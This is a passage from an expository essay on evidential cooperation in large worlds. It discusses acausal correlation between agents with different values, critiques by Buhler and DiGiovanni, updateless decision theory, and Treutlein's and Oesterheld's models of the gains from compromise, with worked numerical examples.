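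Chi and Aldred say that their numbers are illustrative, not estimates, and they list some limits of the model. One is that it assumes a suffering reducer's sharing always makes the other agents more likely to share, which isn't true of agents with rare values. If only ten of the million agents hold a certain value, each of them gains about $1.02 for it by keeping the dollar, but only three cents by sharing. With these influence figures, a value needs roughly 1,000 holders before they gain by cooperating. Agents with rarer values can work this out and will keep their money, so a suffering reducer's choice to share isn't evidence that they will share too.

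Another limit is that the model keeps the surplus the same however varied the agents are, although members of a more varied population probably have more to offer one another. In this model, cooperation looks better when more agents share her values, as the table shows, but Chi and Aldred say that in some models the effect of variety is strong enough to reverse this. They also assume that every agent either shares her values exactly or has values that are neutral from her point of view.

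### Whether agents with other values correlate enough

People who discuss what ECL recommends in practice do not always make this comparison. Lukas Finnveden's *Implications of evidential cooperation in large worlds* uses the working principle that we should benefit the values of people whose decisions might correlate with ours. According to the condition above, a slight correlation with those people is not enough if our correlation with agents who share our values is much stronger.

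We can't read *r* off a record of past choices because, as Oesterheld points out, correlation here means how much we can learn about one choice from another, not how often the two have varied together. If two near-copies had cooperated a thousand times in a row, their record would show no correlation, because neither ever did anything else. Yet someone who didn't know this record and learned that one of them had cooperated should become much more confident that the other had. Estimating *r* therefore requires judging how similar minds are, and people's judgements differ a great deal.

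On the most pessimistic view, an agent correlates only with very close copies of herself. Close copies want mostly the same things she does, so she would have no one to trade with, and *r* would be close to 0. Oesterheld doubts this objection, although he says nobody can settle it without an agreed theory of how agents should reason about such correlations. He replies that very different minds can use the same decision theory. Two agents who both follow EDT may estimate probabilities by entirely different methods and have entirely different values.

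This shows that correlated agents *could* have different values. But two agents who use the same decision theory can still reach different decisions, and this is the critics' main objection. When Chi and Aldred published their introduction in February 2024, they knew of no public critiques of ECL. Two have appeared since, both based on drafts from 2023, and both deny that our choices correlate enough with those of agents with different values. DiGiovanni, who wrote one of them, thinks the problem affects humans and early AI systems, and probably superintelligent ones too. He later commented that the critique "basically holds up", though he thinks other topics matter more.

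The other is Jim Buhler's *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio* ("cause prio" is the choice of which problems to work on). He wrote it in June 2023 and posted it later, warning that it may not reflect his current views. He also says he stated his views more strongly than he held them, and that DiGiovanni makes the same case better. Buhler accepts that everyone should, in theory, engage in ECL, but denies that this should change what anyone does.

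Buhler argues that two agents' decisions correlate only if the agents have compatible decision theories, have come across compatible evidence, and process information similarly enough to reach the same beliefs about whether they correlate. He thinks we underestimate how demanding this is. He imagines a woman, Alice, who learns about ECL. What she concludes from a new fact might depend on her mood, or on the voice, status or appearance of the person who tells her. If two versions of Alice hear the same fact on different days from different people, he doubts that their beliefs would correlate, even though they are nearly the same person.

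He then argues that agents who do meet these conditions usually share an origin. If two animals look and behave exactly alike, the reason is probably common descent. Unrelated species sometimes evolve similar features, but this is rarer, and he thinks it would be rarer still for two minds with unrelated origins to become similar enough for their decisions to correlate. On this view, most agents who correlate with Alice are like her because they developed as she did, so they probably share her values too.

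I'll take Alice's moods before the question of origins. Fragility on its own does not lower *r*.

If factors such as mood or who presented the idea made every agent's choice harder to infer, an agent's influence on those who share her values would shrink in the same proportion as her influence on everyone else. The fragility of these correlations defeats cooperation only if almost none remain except those with close copies.

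It then matters a great deal how common close copies are. Suppose that one in every thousand agents who share her values is a close copy who is certain to choose as she does, and that her influence on everyone else, whatever their values, is 0.0001. Her average influence on agents with her values is then about 0.0011, so *r* is 0.09, well below a third. If only one in 100,000 is such a copy, her average influence on them is 0.00011, and *r* is 0.91. Near-copies therefore do not undermine the case for cooperation if they are rare enough among agents who share her values, which in this example means rarer than about one in 5,000.

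The point about shared origins is harder to answer, but a shared origin is better evidence of similar reasoning than of similar values. People on Earth have a common origin, and many of them had much the same education, yet they disagree about what is worth wanting. If agents who developed as Alice did are the most likely to choose as she does, they include people like her colleagues, some of whom have different goals. Buhler is right that a common origin makes shared values more likely, but the condition allows shared values to make a difference, since it requires only that *r* exceed about a third.

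Buhler also argues that even if Alice correlates with some agents whose values differ from hers, they won't be a random sample of all the agents who reason superrationally, because only certain values are likely to go with a mind that works like hers. To help them, she would have to know their values, and he thinks predicting these is hopeless, since small differences can have large effects. She would be more likely to waste her efforts than to gain from trade. He therefore recommends that she assume ECL changes nothing until someone gives her good evidence that it does.

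Buhler's conclusion depends heavily on the starting assumption that any two agents' decisions do not correlate, with correlation treated as all or nothing for simplicity. In the million-agent model, Alice would then have no influence on anyone else, so only her own dollar would be at stake and she would keep it. Someone who instead assumed a small influence on everyone, with no idea whether it was larger for agents who share her values, would start with *r* at 1 and cooperate, and neither starting point is obviously the neutral one.

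In a footnote, Buhler allows that the gains might still be large if there are an enormous number of correlated agents, even if hardly any of them have different values. The model gives this little support, because a larger population increases the losses from cooperating in the same proportion as the gains, so it cannot compensate for a low ratio.

Chi and Aldred say that the size of the ratio is highly contested, and their introduction takes no position on it. Chi thinks it is high enough. The main reason for optimism is that agents in very different circumstances may face the same abstract decision about whether to commit to cooperating. If they see their situation this way, differences of mood, anatomy and technology may have little effect on the outcome. If their choices instead depend on how each of them came to think about the matter, each agent's choice will mostly influence agents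 with similar histories. Nobody has observed a second civilisation making this choice, so how humans reason is almost the only evidence.

The agents we can influence most may also have the least to offer. Chi and Aldred give the example of close copies of ourselves in other branches under the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. Our influence on them might be strong, but they already want roughly what we want, and they have no more power than we do. A superintelligent AI with alien goals could do far more for our values, but we might have hardly any influence on it. An average ratio can therefore be misleading, because influence on a powerful agent is worth more than the same influence on a weak one.

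### Influence that an agent can use

Chi and Aldred distinguish a person's total acausal influence from the relevant part of it, the part she can use to further her goals. Suppose someone gives to charity out of kindness, and this is evidence that similar people elsewhere do the same. To use this influence, she would have to give *because* her giving is evidence about others. She would then no longer be deciding as they do, since most of them have never thought about acausal influence.

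An act done for a certain reason is evidence only about agents who share that reason. So if someone cooperates because she takes acausal influence seriously, the relevant part of her influence extends only to agents who also take it seriously. Oesterheld is willing to assume that almost no one does. Even if 99.99% of agents don't correlate with her on this decision, he thinks cooperation is still worthwhile if her correlation with the rest is positive and not negligible. If her choice makes each of a billion such agents one percentage point more likely to cooperate, she can expect 10 million more cooperators. She will also help many agents who give nothing back, but he thinks this does not matter.

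In the million-agent model, this loss of influence applies both to agents who share her values and to those who don't, so it leaves *r* unchanged if an interest in acausal reasoning is equally common among people with different values. That may not be true on Earth. Buhler notes that some of those who have argued for changing priorities on the basis of ECL are researchers who work to prevent extreme suffering. If suffering reducers are unusually likely to think about ECL, on Earth and elsewhere, a suffering reducer has more relevant influence on her allies than on others, which counts against cooperating. The evidence is very thin, though, because the idea has spread through a small circle of people on one planet, who may have learned it from one another.

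### Whether influence could be negative

Cooperating might also make some agents *less* likely to cooperate. Oesterheld finds this implausible. Suppose you think that about 0.1% of the evolved agents who have considered ECL cooperate, and you then learn that one of them, picked at random, does. You would naturally raise your estimate slightly, but if her choice correlated negatively with the others', you would have to lower it. He accepts that a few eccentric agents may reason as we do and then do the opposite, but he expects them to be rare because evolution is unlikely to favor such minds.

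An agent might try to become negatively correlated with others on purpose, hoping that her defection would then make them cooperate. She would have to adopt a rule of doing the opposite of what they do, and following it would mean cooperating when they defect. Oesterheld compares her to someone who commits to writing down the 100th digit of π and then writes 6 regardless, hoping to make that digit a 6. If her choice was not already correlated with the others' choices, she gains no more by changing her decision rule than by simply defecting. If it was, her change of rule is evidence that they are changing theirs too.

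He adds that three agents can all act alike, but they cannot all act opposite to one another. If A always does the opposite of B, and B always does the opposite of C, then A and C always do the same.

To generalise this, score each of *n* agents 1 for cooperating and 0 for defecting. The covariance of two agents' scores measures how far they rise and fall together. For scores of this kind it is at most 1/4, which it reaches if the two agents always match and each is as likely to cooperate as to defect. The variance of the total score is the sum of the *n* individual variances, each of which is at most 1/4, plus the covariances of all *n*(*n* − 1) ordered pairs. A variance cannot be negative, so the covariances cannot add up to less than −*n*/4. Dividing by the number of pairs gives the lowest possible average covariance:

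−1 / (4(*n* − 1)).

For three agents, the lowest possible average covariance is −1/8. For a million, it is about −1/4,000,000, while the highest possible average is still 1/4. An average agent's covariances with all the others therefore add up to at least −1/4, however many others there are, but can add up to as much as (*n* − 1)/4.

So if everyone is equally likely to cooperate or defect, an average agent who cooperates should expect at worst one fewer cooperator among all the others combined than if she defected, and at best *n* − 1 more. Oesterheld concludes that if we are unsure about the signs of the correlations, it may be prudent to act as if the positive ones dominate, since little is at stake otherwise. He adds that this depends on how we spread our uncertainty over the possible covariances, and he isn't sure the argument works.

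The limit also applies to an average over all the other agents, whereas ECL depends on the correlation with agents who have different values. Suppose a million agents are split into two equal camps with different values. Everyone within a camp chooses alike, and the two camps always choose differently. Each agent's covariances with the others then add up to exactly −1/4, which is within the limit. But *r* between the camps is −1, so an agent who cooperates can be sure that the other camp defects.

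This gets harder as the number of camps grows, because the same limit applies to the camps themselves. With 100 equal camps whose members all make the same choice, the average covariance between agents from different camps cannot be below −1/396. On average, cooperating would then make an agent in another camp at most about one percentage point less likely to cooperate. So if distant agents hold many different values, cooperating can have little negative influence on most of them.

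Positive influence could still do harm by encouraging cooperation among agents whose values are opposed to one's own. Chi and Aldred argue that an agent should not refuse to cooperate for this reason. If she did, she would be following the rule "cooperate only if more cooperation is good for my values", and her choice would be evidence that others follow the same rule. Agents with opposed values would go on cooperating under that rule, because more cooperation is good for their values, so she would suffer the harm without getting any of the benefit. Chi and Aldred conclude that she should ask whether cooperation is good for the whole range of agents' values, not just for hers.

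### Agents who already know

Information can also remove influence, as the postal clerk's forecast did in the donation game. The same would have happened if the clerk had instead said that all 19 others were cooperating. A player would then have got $38 by cooperating and $43 by defecting.

Cooperation can break down even if only one player learns the other's choice. In the earlier dilemma against a near-copy, defecting always gains a player $1,000. Suppose the near-copy finds out what the agent has chosen before he makes his own choice. If she has cooperated, he gets $1,000,000 by cooperating and $1,001,000 by defecting. If she has defected, he gets nothing by cooperating and $1,000 by defecting. Either way he should defect, even if he follows EDT, because his choice is no longer evidence about hers. She can work this out in advance, so her cooperating is no longer evidence that he will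 cooperate, and she should defect as well. They each end up with $1,000.

Distant agents cannot observe what we do, but some might be able to predict it. An advanced civilisation could perhaps simulate others at our stage of development in enough detail to know what they tend to choose. It would then be in the near-copy's position. This would be a serious loss, because civilisations that could make such predictions are also likely to be among those most able to help us.

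A commenter on *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, a page of replies to common objections, observes that learning about the other agent seems good for acausal trade and bad for ECL. The commenter suspects, probably correctly, that the two cases involve different kinds of knowledge. Learning how the other agent reasons can reveal that one has influence on him, while learning what he will do removes that influence. Hofstadter's letter gave the players knowledge about how the others reasoned. In practice, it may be difficult to learn much about how someone reasons without also learning what he will decide.

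### Updatelessness

Oesterheld's answer to the problem of harmful knowledge is that agents should be updateless, like the ladder players who keep giving after they learn their positions. He explains the idea with counterfactual mugging, in which a perfectly reliable predictor tosses a coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks you for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid had the coin landed tails. The coin has landed tails, and you must decide whether to pay.

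Once you know this, paying costs you $100 and gains you nothing. But before the toss, you would have committed to paying if you could, because that policy had an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. An updateless agent pays even if she made no such commitment, because she follows the policy she would have committed to.

Updateless agents still act on what they learn. Someone who bites into an apple and finds it tastes foul will throw it away, which is also what she would have planned in advance to do with a foul apple. Deciding on the spot and following an advance plan lead to different choices only in unusual cases, such as when other agents' behaviour depends on what she would do in situations that may never arise.

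If the players in the donation game are updateless, the clerk's forecast doesn't stop them from cooperating. Before hearing it, each would have preferred that everyone cooperate whatever the clerk says, so they all cooperate, and the clerk can no longer truthfully predict that most will defect. Similarly, the near-copy who learns that the agent has cooperated will cooperate too, because he acts on the policy he would have chosen before he found out. The agent regains her influence on him, but only to the extent that his choice of policy resembles hers.

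CDT agents would also commit themselves in some of these cases. Oesterheld imagines that the predictor announces a donation game for the next day with payoffs a thousand times higher, in which the other players will be atom-by-atom copies of the agent made that night. A CDT agent who doesn't care about her copies' wealth knows that if she does nothing, everyone will defect and she will get $5,000. If she can bind herself to cooperate before the copies are made, perhaps by self-hypnosis, this will cause them to be bound as well, and she will get $38,000.

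This argument gives CDT agents no general reason to engage in ECL. Agents in distant regions will not be copies of anyone's future self, so binding oneself now has no effect on them. Oesterheld thinks a weaker form of the argument works if the many-worlds interpretation is true, since future branches descend from the present world.

DiGiovanni rejects updatelessness even for agents who accept that acausal influence matters. He says that he cares only about the real world, and that paying in counterfactual mugging means acting as though one cared about a world in which the coin landed heads, which does not exist. He thinks the usual justification for paying relies on norms of consistency over time, which he sees no independent reason to accept. In a related case, Parfit's hitchhiker, a driver will rescue a stranded man only if he predicts that the man will pay him once they reach a cash machine.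 Before the rescue, the man is better off being someone who will pay, but at the cash machine he is better off not paying, and DiGiovanni doesn't find it strange that the man's incentives differ at the two times.

Oesterheld bases his argument on commitment. He thinks an agent who would have bound herself in advance to be updateless should act as though she had. He mentions justifications that don't rely on commitment, but considers them more complicated and less well established. DiGiovanni asks why a later self would honour a commitment when doing so is no longer in its interest. If no one has a good answer, a suffering reducer has to leave out of her calculation any agent who can already predict what she will do.

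## Where the gains come from and which values can share in them

Even if distant agents choose as the suffering reducer does, she gains only if effort spent on another value system achieves more than the same effort spent on her own. In the million-agent model this was true by assumption, because each dollar an agent gave up became three dollars to share. Outside the model nobody multiplies the money, so the gains must come from differences between regions or between values.

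### Why help can be worth more than it costs

One source of gains is diminishing returns within a region. Someone who wants to preserve species will save the easiest ones first, and the last few will each take a lot of resources. In a region whose inhabitants never cared about species, the easy ones have yet to be saved, so the same resources would save more species there.

Suppose two agents in separate regions have 100 units of resources each, and a value's achievement in a region is the square root of the resources devoted to it there. If both agents serve only their own values, each value gets √100 = 10. If both split their resources evenly, each value gets √50, or about 7.07, in each region, for a total of 14.1 and a gain of 41%. The first units an agent gives away reduce her own value's achievement the least. Giving away one unit lowers it in her region from 10 to 9.95 and raises the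 achievement of the other agent's value there from 0 to 1. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, connects this with Robin Hanson's idea of "marginal charity", which is that someone who has been pursuing only her own goal can begin to help others while giving up almost nothing.

This works only if diminishing returns apply separately in each region. If the value depended on the square root of total spending on it across both regions, an even split would give √(50 + 50) = 10, the same as before.

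Oesterheld gives an example in which two agents gain nothing by cooperating. A queen in one universe wants only to make as many paperclips as possible, and a king in another wants only staples. Each has 100 tons of steel and knows that the other uses the same decision algorithm, so their choices correlate perfectly. But if the queen turns some of her steel into staples and the king makes the same tonnage of paperclips in return, she still ends up with the 100 tons of paperclips that she could have made alone. In a variant, each monarch gets more efficient with scale. If output is the square of the tonnage, for example, 100 tons in one universe make 10,000 paperclips, while 50 tons in each universe make only 5,000 in total, so a compromise would halve what both of them get.

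The monarchs can trade if their universes differ. Suppose a ton of the queen's steel makes one box of paperclips or two boxes of staples, and the king's steel is the other way round. If each serves only their own goal, they make 100 boxes of each product. If each makes what the other wants, they make 200 of each. This is comparative advantage. Regions might differ in this way because of their materials, energy supply, or neighbours. For example, an agent surrounded by warring civilisations has chances to make peace that an agent in an empty region lacks.

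But comparative advantage can also favour each agent pursuing its own values. Oesterheld notes that the queen may be better at making paperclips because she has spent her life doing it and knows exactly what counts as a good one, while the king has to guess. Oesterheld doesn't expect this to matter much at present, because agents with different goals need many of the same means, such as money and political influence. That is a fair point about gathering resources, but an agent that has to guess what another values is still at a disadvantage when spending them.

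The remaining source of gain is that one act can sometimes serve two goals. A citizen can be both happy and virtuous, for example, whereas a paperclip cannot also be a staple. Suppose a unit of resources can produce 1 unit of happiness, 1 of virtue, or 0.8 of each in a society that aims at both. If one agent pursues only happiness and another only virtue, each gets 1 unit of what they value. If both agents pursue both goals, each gets 1.6.

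Both sides can gain even if they have different kinds of goals. In an example that Treutlein adapts from Stuart Armstrong, Alice has 10 units of resources and Bob has 5. Alice's value rises in proportion to the total spent on it, while Bob's is the square root of twice what each region spends on it, added across the two regions. If each spends only on their own value, Alice gets 10 and Bob gets √10, or about 3.16. Treutlein then applies John Nash's bargaining rule, which maximizes the product of their gains. Alice spends 1.85 units on Bob's value, and Bob spends 3.15 on hers. Alice ends up with 11.3 and Bob with about 3.85. Bob can give up most of his resources because his returns diminish so steeply that a smaller amount from Alice more than makes up for the loss.

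### What everyone else does

To generalise such cases, Treutlein sorts agents into types. An agent's type covers her values and her situation, including what she is able to do for each value system. She knows her own type but has only beliefs about other agents' types, and agents of the same type act alike. In slightly simplified notation, an agent of type *t* among *n* agents has the expected utility

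EU(*t*) = *u*(*t* → *t*) + (*n* − 1) × Σ *p*(*t′* | *t*) × *u*(*t′* → *t*).

Here *u*(*t′* → *t*) is how much an agent of type *t′* does for the values of type *t*, and *p*(*t′* | *t*) is the probability an agent of type *t* assigns to any given other agent having type *t′*. The sum runs over all types, including *t*. The first term is what the agent of type *t* does for her own values, and the rest is what everyone else does for them.

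When there are many agents, she can expect far more value from the others than from her own actions. Suppose there are a million others, each with a 1% chance of sharing her values, and each one who shares them produces 10 units. She can then expect 100,000 units from them, compared with 10 from herself. She can therefore ignore what happens in her own region when choosing between policies and consider only what each policy indicates about everyone else.

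Very rare values are the exception. Treutlein points out that if there are about as many types as agents, an agent can expect only a few others of any given type, however large the universe is, so her own contribution is significant again. This fits the earlier result that a value needed roughly 1,000 holders before they gained by cooperating.

The condition for a gain follows from the formula. Let *a*(*t′* → *t*) be what an agent of type *t′* does for type *t* when everyone serves their own values, and *b*(*t′* → *t*) what she does under some compromise. Type *t* gains if her expected utility under the compromise is at least as high as without it. With many agents we can drop the first term of each, divide by *n* − 1, and move the losses to the right-hand side:

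Σ *p*(*t′* | *t*) × [*b*(*t′* → *t*) − *a*(*t′* → *t*)] ≥ *p*(*t* | *t*) × [*a*(*t* → *t*) − *b*(*t* → *t*)],

where the sum now covers only the types other than *t*. The left-hand side is the extra help that she expects from agents with other values. The right-hand side is what she loses because agents with her own values divert effort to others. In the summary of Treutlein's paper, *a* and *b* seem to have changed places on the left, so that extra help would count against the compromise, but a later result in the paper has them the right way round.

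If an agent is certain that everyone shares her type, she expects no benefit from agents of other types, so she cannot gain. If she thinks another agent is three times as likely to have her values as to have those of a single other type, then for her to gain, each agent of that type has to do more than three times as much for her values as each agent who shares them gives up.

*p* can also account for doubts about correlation. Treutlein shows that agents who do not reason as she does drop out of the comparison, which has the same effect as giving their types less weight. So *p* can reflect both how common a type is and how responsive its members are to her choice. If two value systems are equally common but agents with the other one are only a third as responsive, she should calculate as if another agent had her values with probability 3/4 and the other values with probability 1/4. When the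 two value systems are equally common, the influence ratio *r* is therefore *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is now the weight on the other value system.

All this assumes that the agents start from the same beliefs about how types are distributed, and that they all know this. Treutlein warns that without that assumption the gains may shrink further or the analysis may break down altogether.

### How quickly the gains shrink

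Treutlein works out what happens to the gains as agents become more confident that others share their values. Take two value systems and give each agent one unit of resources, with square-root returns in every region. Let *p* be the probability that another agent has the other values, and suppose that every agent spends a share *x* of her resources on the values that are not her own. From each other agent she then expects

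(1 − *p*) × √(1 − *x*) + *p* × √*x*.

Without a compromise she expects 1 − *p*. The expression is largest when √*x* / √(1 − *x*) = *p*/(1 − *p*), so the best share to give is

*x* = *p*² / ((1 − *p*)² + *p*²).

At that share she expects √((1 − *p*)² + *p*²). Dividing by 1 − *p* shows that her gain, as a fraction of what she would otherwise have had, is

√(1 + (*p*/(1 − *p*))²) − 1.

Treutlein uses *p* for the opposite belief, that another agent has one's own values, but his formulas are the same once the letters are exchanged. In his plot, as the formulas imply, the gain is highest when *p* is 1/2 and falls roughly in proportion to the square of *p* as *p* approaches zero.

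| Chance that another agent has the other values | Share given (square-root returns) | Gain (square-root returns) | Gain (logarithmic returns, 100 units) | Gain (logarithmic returns, a billion units) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1/2** | 50% | 41% | 70% | 93% |
| **1/4** | 10% | 5% | 17% | 30% |
| **1/10** | 1.2% | 0.6% | 3% | 9% |

Treutlein credits Armstrong with noticing this "double decrease" under square-root returns. When *p* falls, fewer agents can help a suffering reducer, and each of them gives less. At *p* = 1/10, she would still put 98.8% of her resources into reducing suffering.

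With logarithmic returns, the gains decline more slowly as *p* falls. Each side then gives the other a share *p* of its resources, and a small share is worth nearly as much as a large one. For an agent with a billion units, a tenth of them is worth 89% as much as all of them. The value she gets from each helper therefore hardly falls with *p*, and she loses mainly because there are fewer helpers. Treutlein links this to the engineer Eric Drexler's "Paretotopia", a situation in which getting a deal at all matters far more than getting a good share of it. The exact percentages depend on a convention that one unit of resources is worth nothing, but the slower decline does not.

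These curves describe some values better than others. Saving species or languages plausibly has steeply diminishing returns. A total utilitarian has nearly linear returns if her civilisation can create happy lives using a constant amount of resources per life. If others can also do no more for her than she can do for them, then, like the paperclip queen, she gains nothing at any value of *p*.

The gain also grows with the number of value systems. In the square-root case with *m* equally common value systems that do not help or hinder one another, the best symmetrical compromise gives each a gain of √(1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*²) − 1. Here *r* is an agent's influence over an agent with any one of the other value systems, divided by her influence over an agent who shares her values.

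| Influence ratio *r* | 2 value systems | 10 value systems | 100 value systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 41% | 216% | 900% |
| **1/3** | 5% | 41% | 246% |
| **1/9** | 0.6% | 5% | 49% |

So variety can make up for weak influence on agents with other values. At a ratio of 1/3, the gain is 5% with two value systems and 246% with a hundred. The second figure is probably too optimistic, because it assumes square-root returns, under which the first small amount of help does a lot of good. With a hundred value systems and a ratio of 1, an agent gives each one 1% of her resources and achieves a tenth of what she could have achieved for it with all her resources. If finding out what a value system wants takes resources, or if small contributions achieve nothing, she should help only a few value systems, and the gains will be closer to those on the left of the table.

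### Values that others cannot serve

Agents elsewhere can help satisfy a value only if it extends beyond its holder's own region. Oesterheld illustrates this with the Namuhs, an advanced species in a distant part of the multiverse who are more interested in problems of acausal cooperation than humans are. But they can't be partners for us, because they care only about Namuhs. Their bodies need slightly different laws of physics, so no Namuh could live here, and they don't care about simulated Namuhs. Nothing we do can matter to them, so the prospect of gains from distant agents gives them no reason to help us.

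Few people are this parochial. Oesterheld distinguishes the Namuhs from people who think only a few species are conscious and care about those species wherever they live. If humans met the Namuhs' standard for consciousness, our treatment of one another would matter to them.

We may also be unable to help fulfil some universalist values. Oesterheld imagines a civilisation of brilliant mathematicians who want interesting mathematical knowledge to exist, but who see no added value in proving a theorem again once someone, anywhere, has proved it. We don't know what they have already proved, and they would probably find anything that we could.

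Two people with opposed values, such as one who wants as many paperclips as possible and one who wants as few as possible, have nothing to offer each other on that subject, but they may still gain if they care about something else. Oesterheld quotes Ord's observation that charities on either side of the gun-control debate could agree to redirect some of their opposing spending to a cause they both support, such as aid to poor countries. Both would gain on aid without losing ground on guns. Oesterheld extends this to distant cooperators who are evenly divided on some issue and concludes that none of them should act on it. A person who cares only about that issue neither gains nor loses.

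Cooperation also does little for a value that requires every region to comply. In the earlier example, each of 1,000 regions had a 1% chance of a certain atrocity, so the chance that it happened nowhere was about one in 23,000. If cooperators control 100 of the regions and prevent the atrocity in all of them, the chance that the other 900 all avoid it is still only about one in 8,500. Someone who wants the atrocity to happen in as few regions as possible gains more, because each protected region lowers the expected number, which falls from 10 to 9.

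### Values about the whole

Treutlein's formula applies only to additively separable values. He regrets that this excludes some notable ones, such as concern for the average happiness of everyone in the multiverse. With values like these, what an agent should do depends on what the other agents do, and she cannot communicate with them.

Oesterheld shows the difficulty with a game adapted from Hofstadter. Twenty people receive the same letter. If exactly five of them reply, those five get a billion dollars each, and otherwise nobody gets anything. The players reason alike, but they get nothing if they all reply or if none of them does. Their best strategy is for each to reply with a probability of one quarter. Exactly five then reply about 20% of the time, so each player has about a 5% chance of winning. If the letters were numbered from 1 to 20, the players might all settle on the rule that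 numbers 1 to 5 reply, which would make the prize certain, but distant civilisations have no such numbers.

Wanting something to happen *at least* once is easier to handle. Suppose 1,000 correlated civilisations each want somebody, somewhere, to prove a difficult theorem. If each takes on the work with a probability of 0.5%, an average of five will do it, and the chance that none does is 0.7%. But they need to know roughly how many civilisations there are. If there are only 100, the same rule leaves the theorem unproved 61% of the time, and if there are 10,000, about fifty do the same work.

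In a very large population, changes in average welfare can almost be added up like changes in a sum. Creating a group of people changes the average roughly in proportion to the size of the group times the difference between its average welfare and the existing average. If the existing average is 50, someone who cares about average welfare can count each new life at 40 as −10 and each new life at 60 as +10, and add these up across regions. All cooperators who want to serve this value then need the same estimate of the average. If they all assume 50 and the truth is 30, they will all refrain from creating lives at 40, which would have raised the average.

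Oesterheld advises agents with additive values not to ignore these complications, even if they would prefer to, because other cooperators might adopt exclusions of their own.

### Concerns that many agents share

Oesterheld suggests that a compromise will move resources towards concerns that many cooperators share. He calls these concerns "universalist", but how many agents share a value is separate from how widely the value applies. For example, the paperclip queen wants paperclips in every universe, but hardly any other agents share that value.

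Suppose 100 agents each have one unit of resources. Each agent cares about welfare everywhere and about a private concern that none of the others shares. She values a unit spent on welfare at 0.4 and a unit spent on her private concern at 0.6. On her own, she spends her unit on the private concern and gets 0.6. If all 100 spend their units on welfare, each gets 40. They gain from cooperating even with linear returns, because all 100 agents value each unit spent on welfare.

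If returns diminish, the shift is less complete but still large. With square-root returns, an agent acting alone would spend about 31% of her resources on welfare. In a compromise that gives all 100 agents equal weight, about 98% of each region's resources would go to welfare.

Oesterheld finds the argument persuasive but "not as strong as it initially seems". People's values may not be weighted sums like these. He thinks most people care almost exclusively about their own well-being until it reaches some threshold. If reaching it takes 90% of an agent's resources, only the other 10% can go to shared concerns. Some agents may have no shared concerns at all, and for them the shift is a loss. If half of the 100 agents are like this, they will stay out, and the remaining 50 will get 20 each by spending on welfare, which still makes the shift well worthwhile for them.

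Many private concerns have opponents as well as supporters, which also favours the argument. Oesterheld mentions Marxism, Islam and the United States, which many people like and many others dislike, so a compromise might give these concerns little weight either way. However, people may share some concerns in name only, which would weaken the argument. For example, progressives may think it unfair that some people are much richer than others, while libertarians may think it unfair to take that extra wealth from them.

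The strength of the case also depends on whether the private concern is parochial. If an agent cares about her own family, no one in another region is working for that family, so by giving up her unit she loses only what she could have done herself. Spending the unit on her family is worth 0.6 to her. Spending it on welfare is worth 0.4, plus 0.4 for each other agent who makes the same choice because of the correlation. Welfare is therefore the better use if her choice brings about, in expectation, more than half of one other such choice. In a universe with a million agents, an influence of 0.001 on each would bring about 1,000. If her private concern is rare but universalist, such as a religion that she wants to flourish everywhere, its other holders will probably divert resources from it when she does, and she has to count the loss of their contributions too.

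Taken literally, the calculation implies that a parent with a modest concern for distant strangers should give them everything. Few parents would accept this, and they can reject it without doubting the decision theory. They can say that a very large sum of distant benefits does not by itself outweigh their concern for their children. The argument is strongest for people who would trade personal concerns against distant benefits at a fixed rate, and for resources left over once more personal concerns are satisfied.

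### When wider cooperation does harm

Treutlein shows that when two agents cooperate by serving each other's values, a third agent whose values suffer as a result can end up worse off than if everyone had served only their own values. Chi and Aldred argued that abstaining would not help her, because the agents who gain from cooperation would continue without her and she would only miss its benefits.

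Whether she should join then depends on how large those benefits are. Suppose there are 100 regions, each run by one agent. Every agent can, with almost no effort, settle a wild planet or return a settled one to the wild, and can also preserve the region's old languages. Thirty agents want more settled planets. Ten want fewer, and also want languages preserved. The other sixty care about neither. Cooperators side with the majority on planets, and they preserve languages if the agents who want this also cooperate. Suppose the ten value preserving one region's languages half as much as one wild planet.

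| | Net planets settled | Regions that preserve languages | Worth to the ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nobody cooperates** | 20 | 10 | −15 |
| **The ten refuse, the rest cooperate** | 80 | 10 | −75 |
| **Everyone cooperates** | 100 | 100 | −50 |

The ten would prefer that nobody cooperated, but their refusal would not bring that about. Their choice is between −75 if they refuse and −50 if they join, so they should join.

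This answer changes if the ten care less about languages. If the languages of one region are worth less than about 0.22 of a planet to them, joining is worse than refusing, because they would settle planets they want left wild and get too little in return. Above about 0.89, they do better when everyone cooperates than when nobody does. In between, they should still take part, even though they are worse off than if nobody cooperated. Chi and Aldred's reply covers that middle range, but not someone who cares only about an issue on which most cooperators oppose her. Other cooperators could bring her in by settling fewer planets, though that would depend on how much weight a compromise gives to a minority.

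## Settling on a compromise without communication

Distant cooperators cannot negotiate how much weight a compromise gives to a minority, or to anyone else. Each has to work out the terms alone and rely on the others to arrive at much the same ones. In Hofstadter's game this was easy, because all the players were in the same position and had only one way to cooperate.

Oesterheld gives an example without that symmetry, in which three players can send each other cake. They reason very similarly and know each other's tastes and holdings, but they can't talk, and each must send her cake before receiving any. Player 1 has one vanilla cake and one strawberry cake, and likes vanilla twice as much as strawberry. Player 2 has three vanilla cakes but likes strawberry four times as much as vanilla. Player 3 has one strawberry cake and likes both flavours equally.

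Suppose each player values a cake of their less favoured flavour at 1 unit. The table gives each player's cakes and what they are worth to that player, with S for strawberry and V for vanilla.

| | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Everyone keeps their own** | 1 S + 1 V = 3 | 3 V = 3 | 1 S = 1 |
| **Division A** | 1 S + 2 V = 5 | 1 S = 4 | 2 V = 2 |
| **Division B** | 3 V = 6 | 1 S = 4 | 1 S + 1 V = 2 |
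| **Division C** | 2 V = 4 | 2 S = 8 | 2 V = 2 |

If all three players follow CDT, each keeps all her cake, although they would all prefer any of the divisions. Oesterheld gives division A. If player 1 then swaps her strawberry cake for one of player 3's vanilla cakes, she gains and player 3 loses nothing. The result is division B. Division C is much better for player 2 and worse for player 1. Since the players can cut the cakes, infinitely many other divisions also leave everyone better off.

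Suppose players 1 and 3 aim for C while player 2 aims for B. Players 1 and 3 both send their strawberry cakes to player 2, who sends two vanilla cakes to player 1 and one to player 3. They end up with 6, 8 and 1 respectively, so player 3 gains nothing by taking part. Even players with identical decision algorithms face this problem, because a player who sends some strawberry cake cannot tell how much vanilla cake her choice indicates she will receive.

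### One weighted sum for everyone

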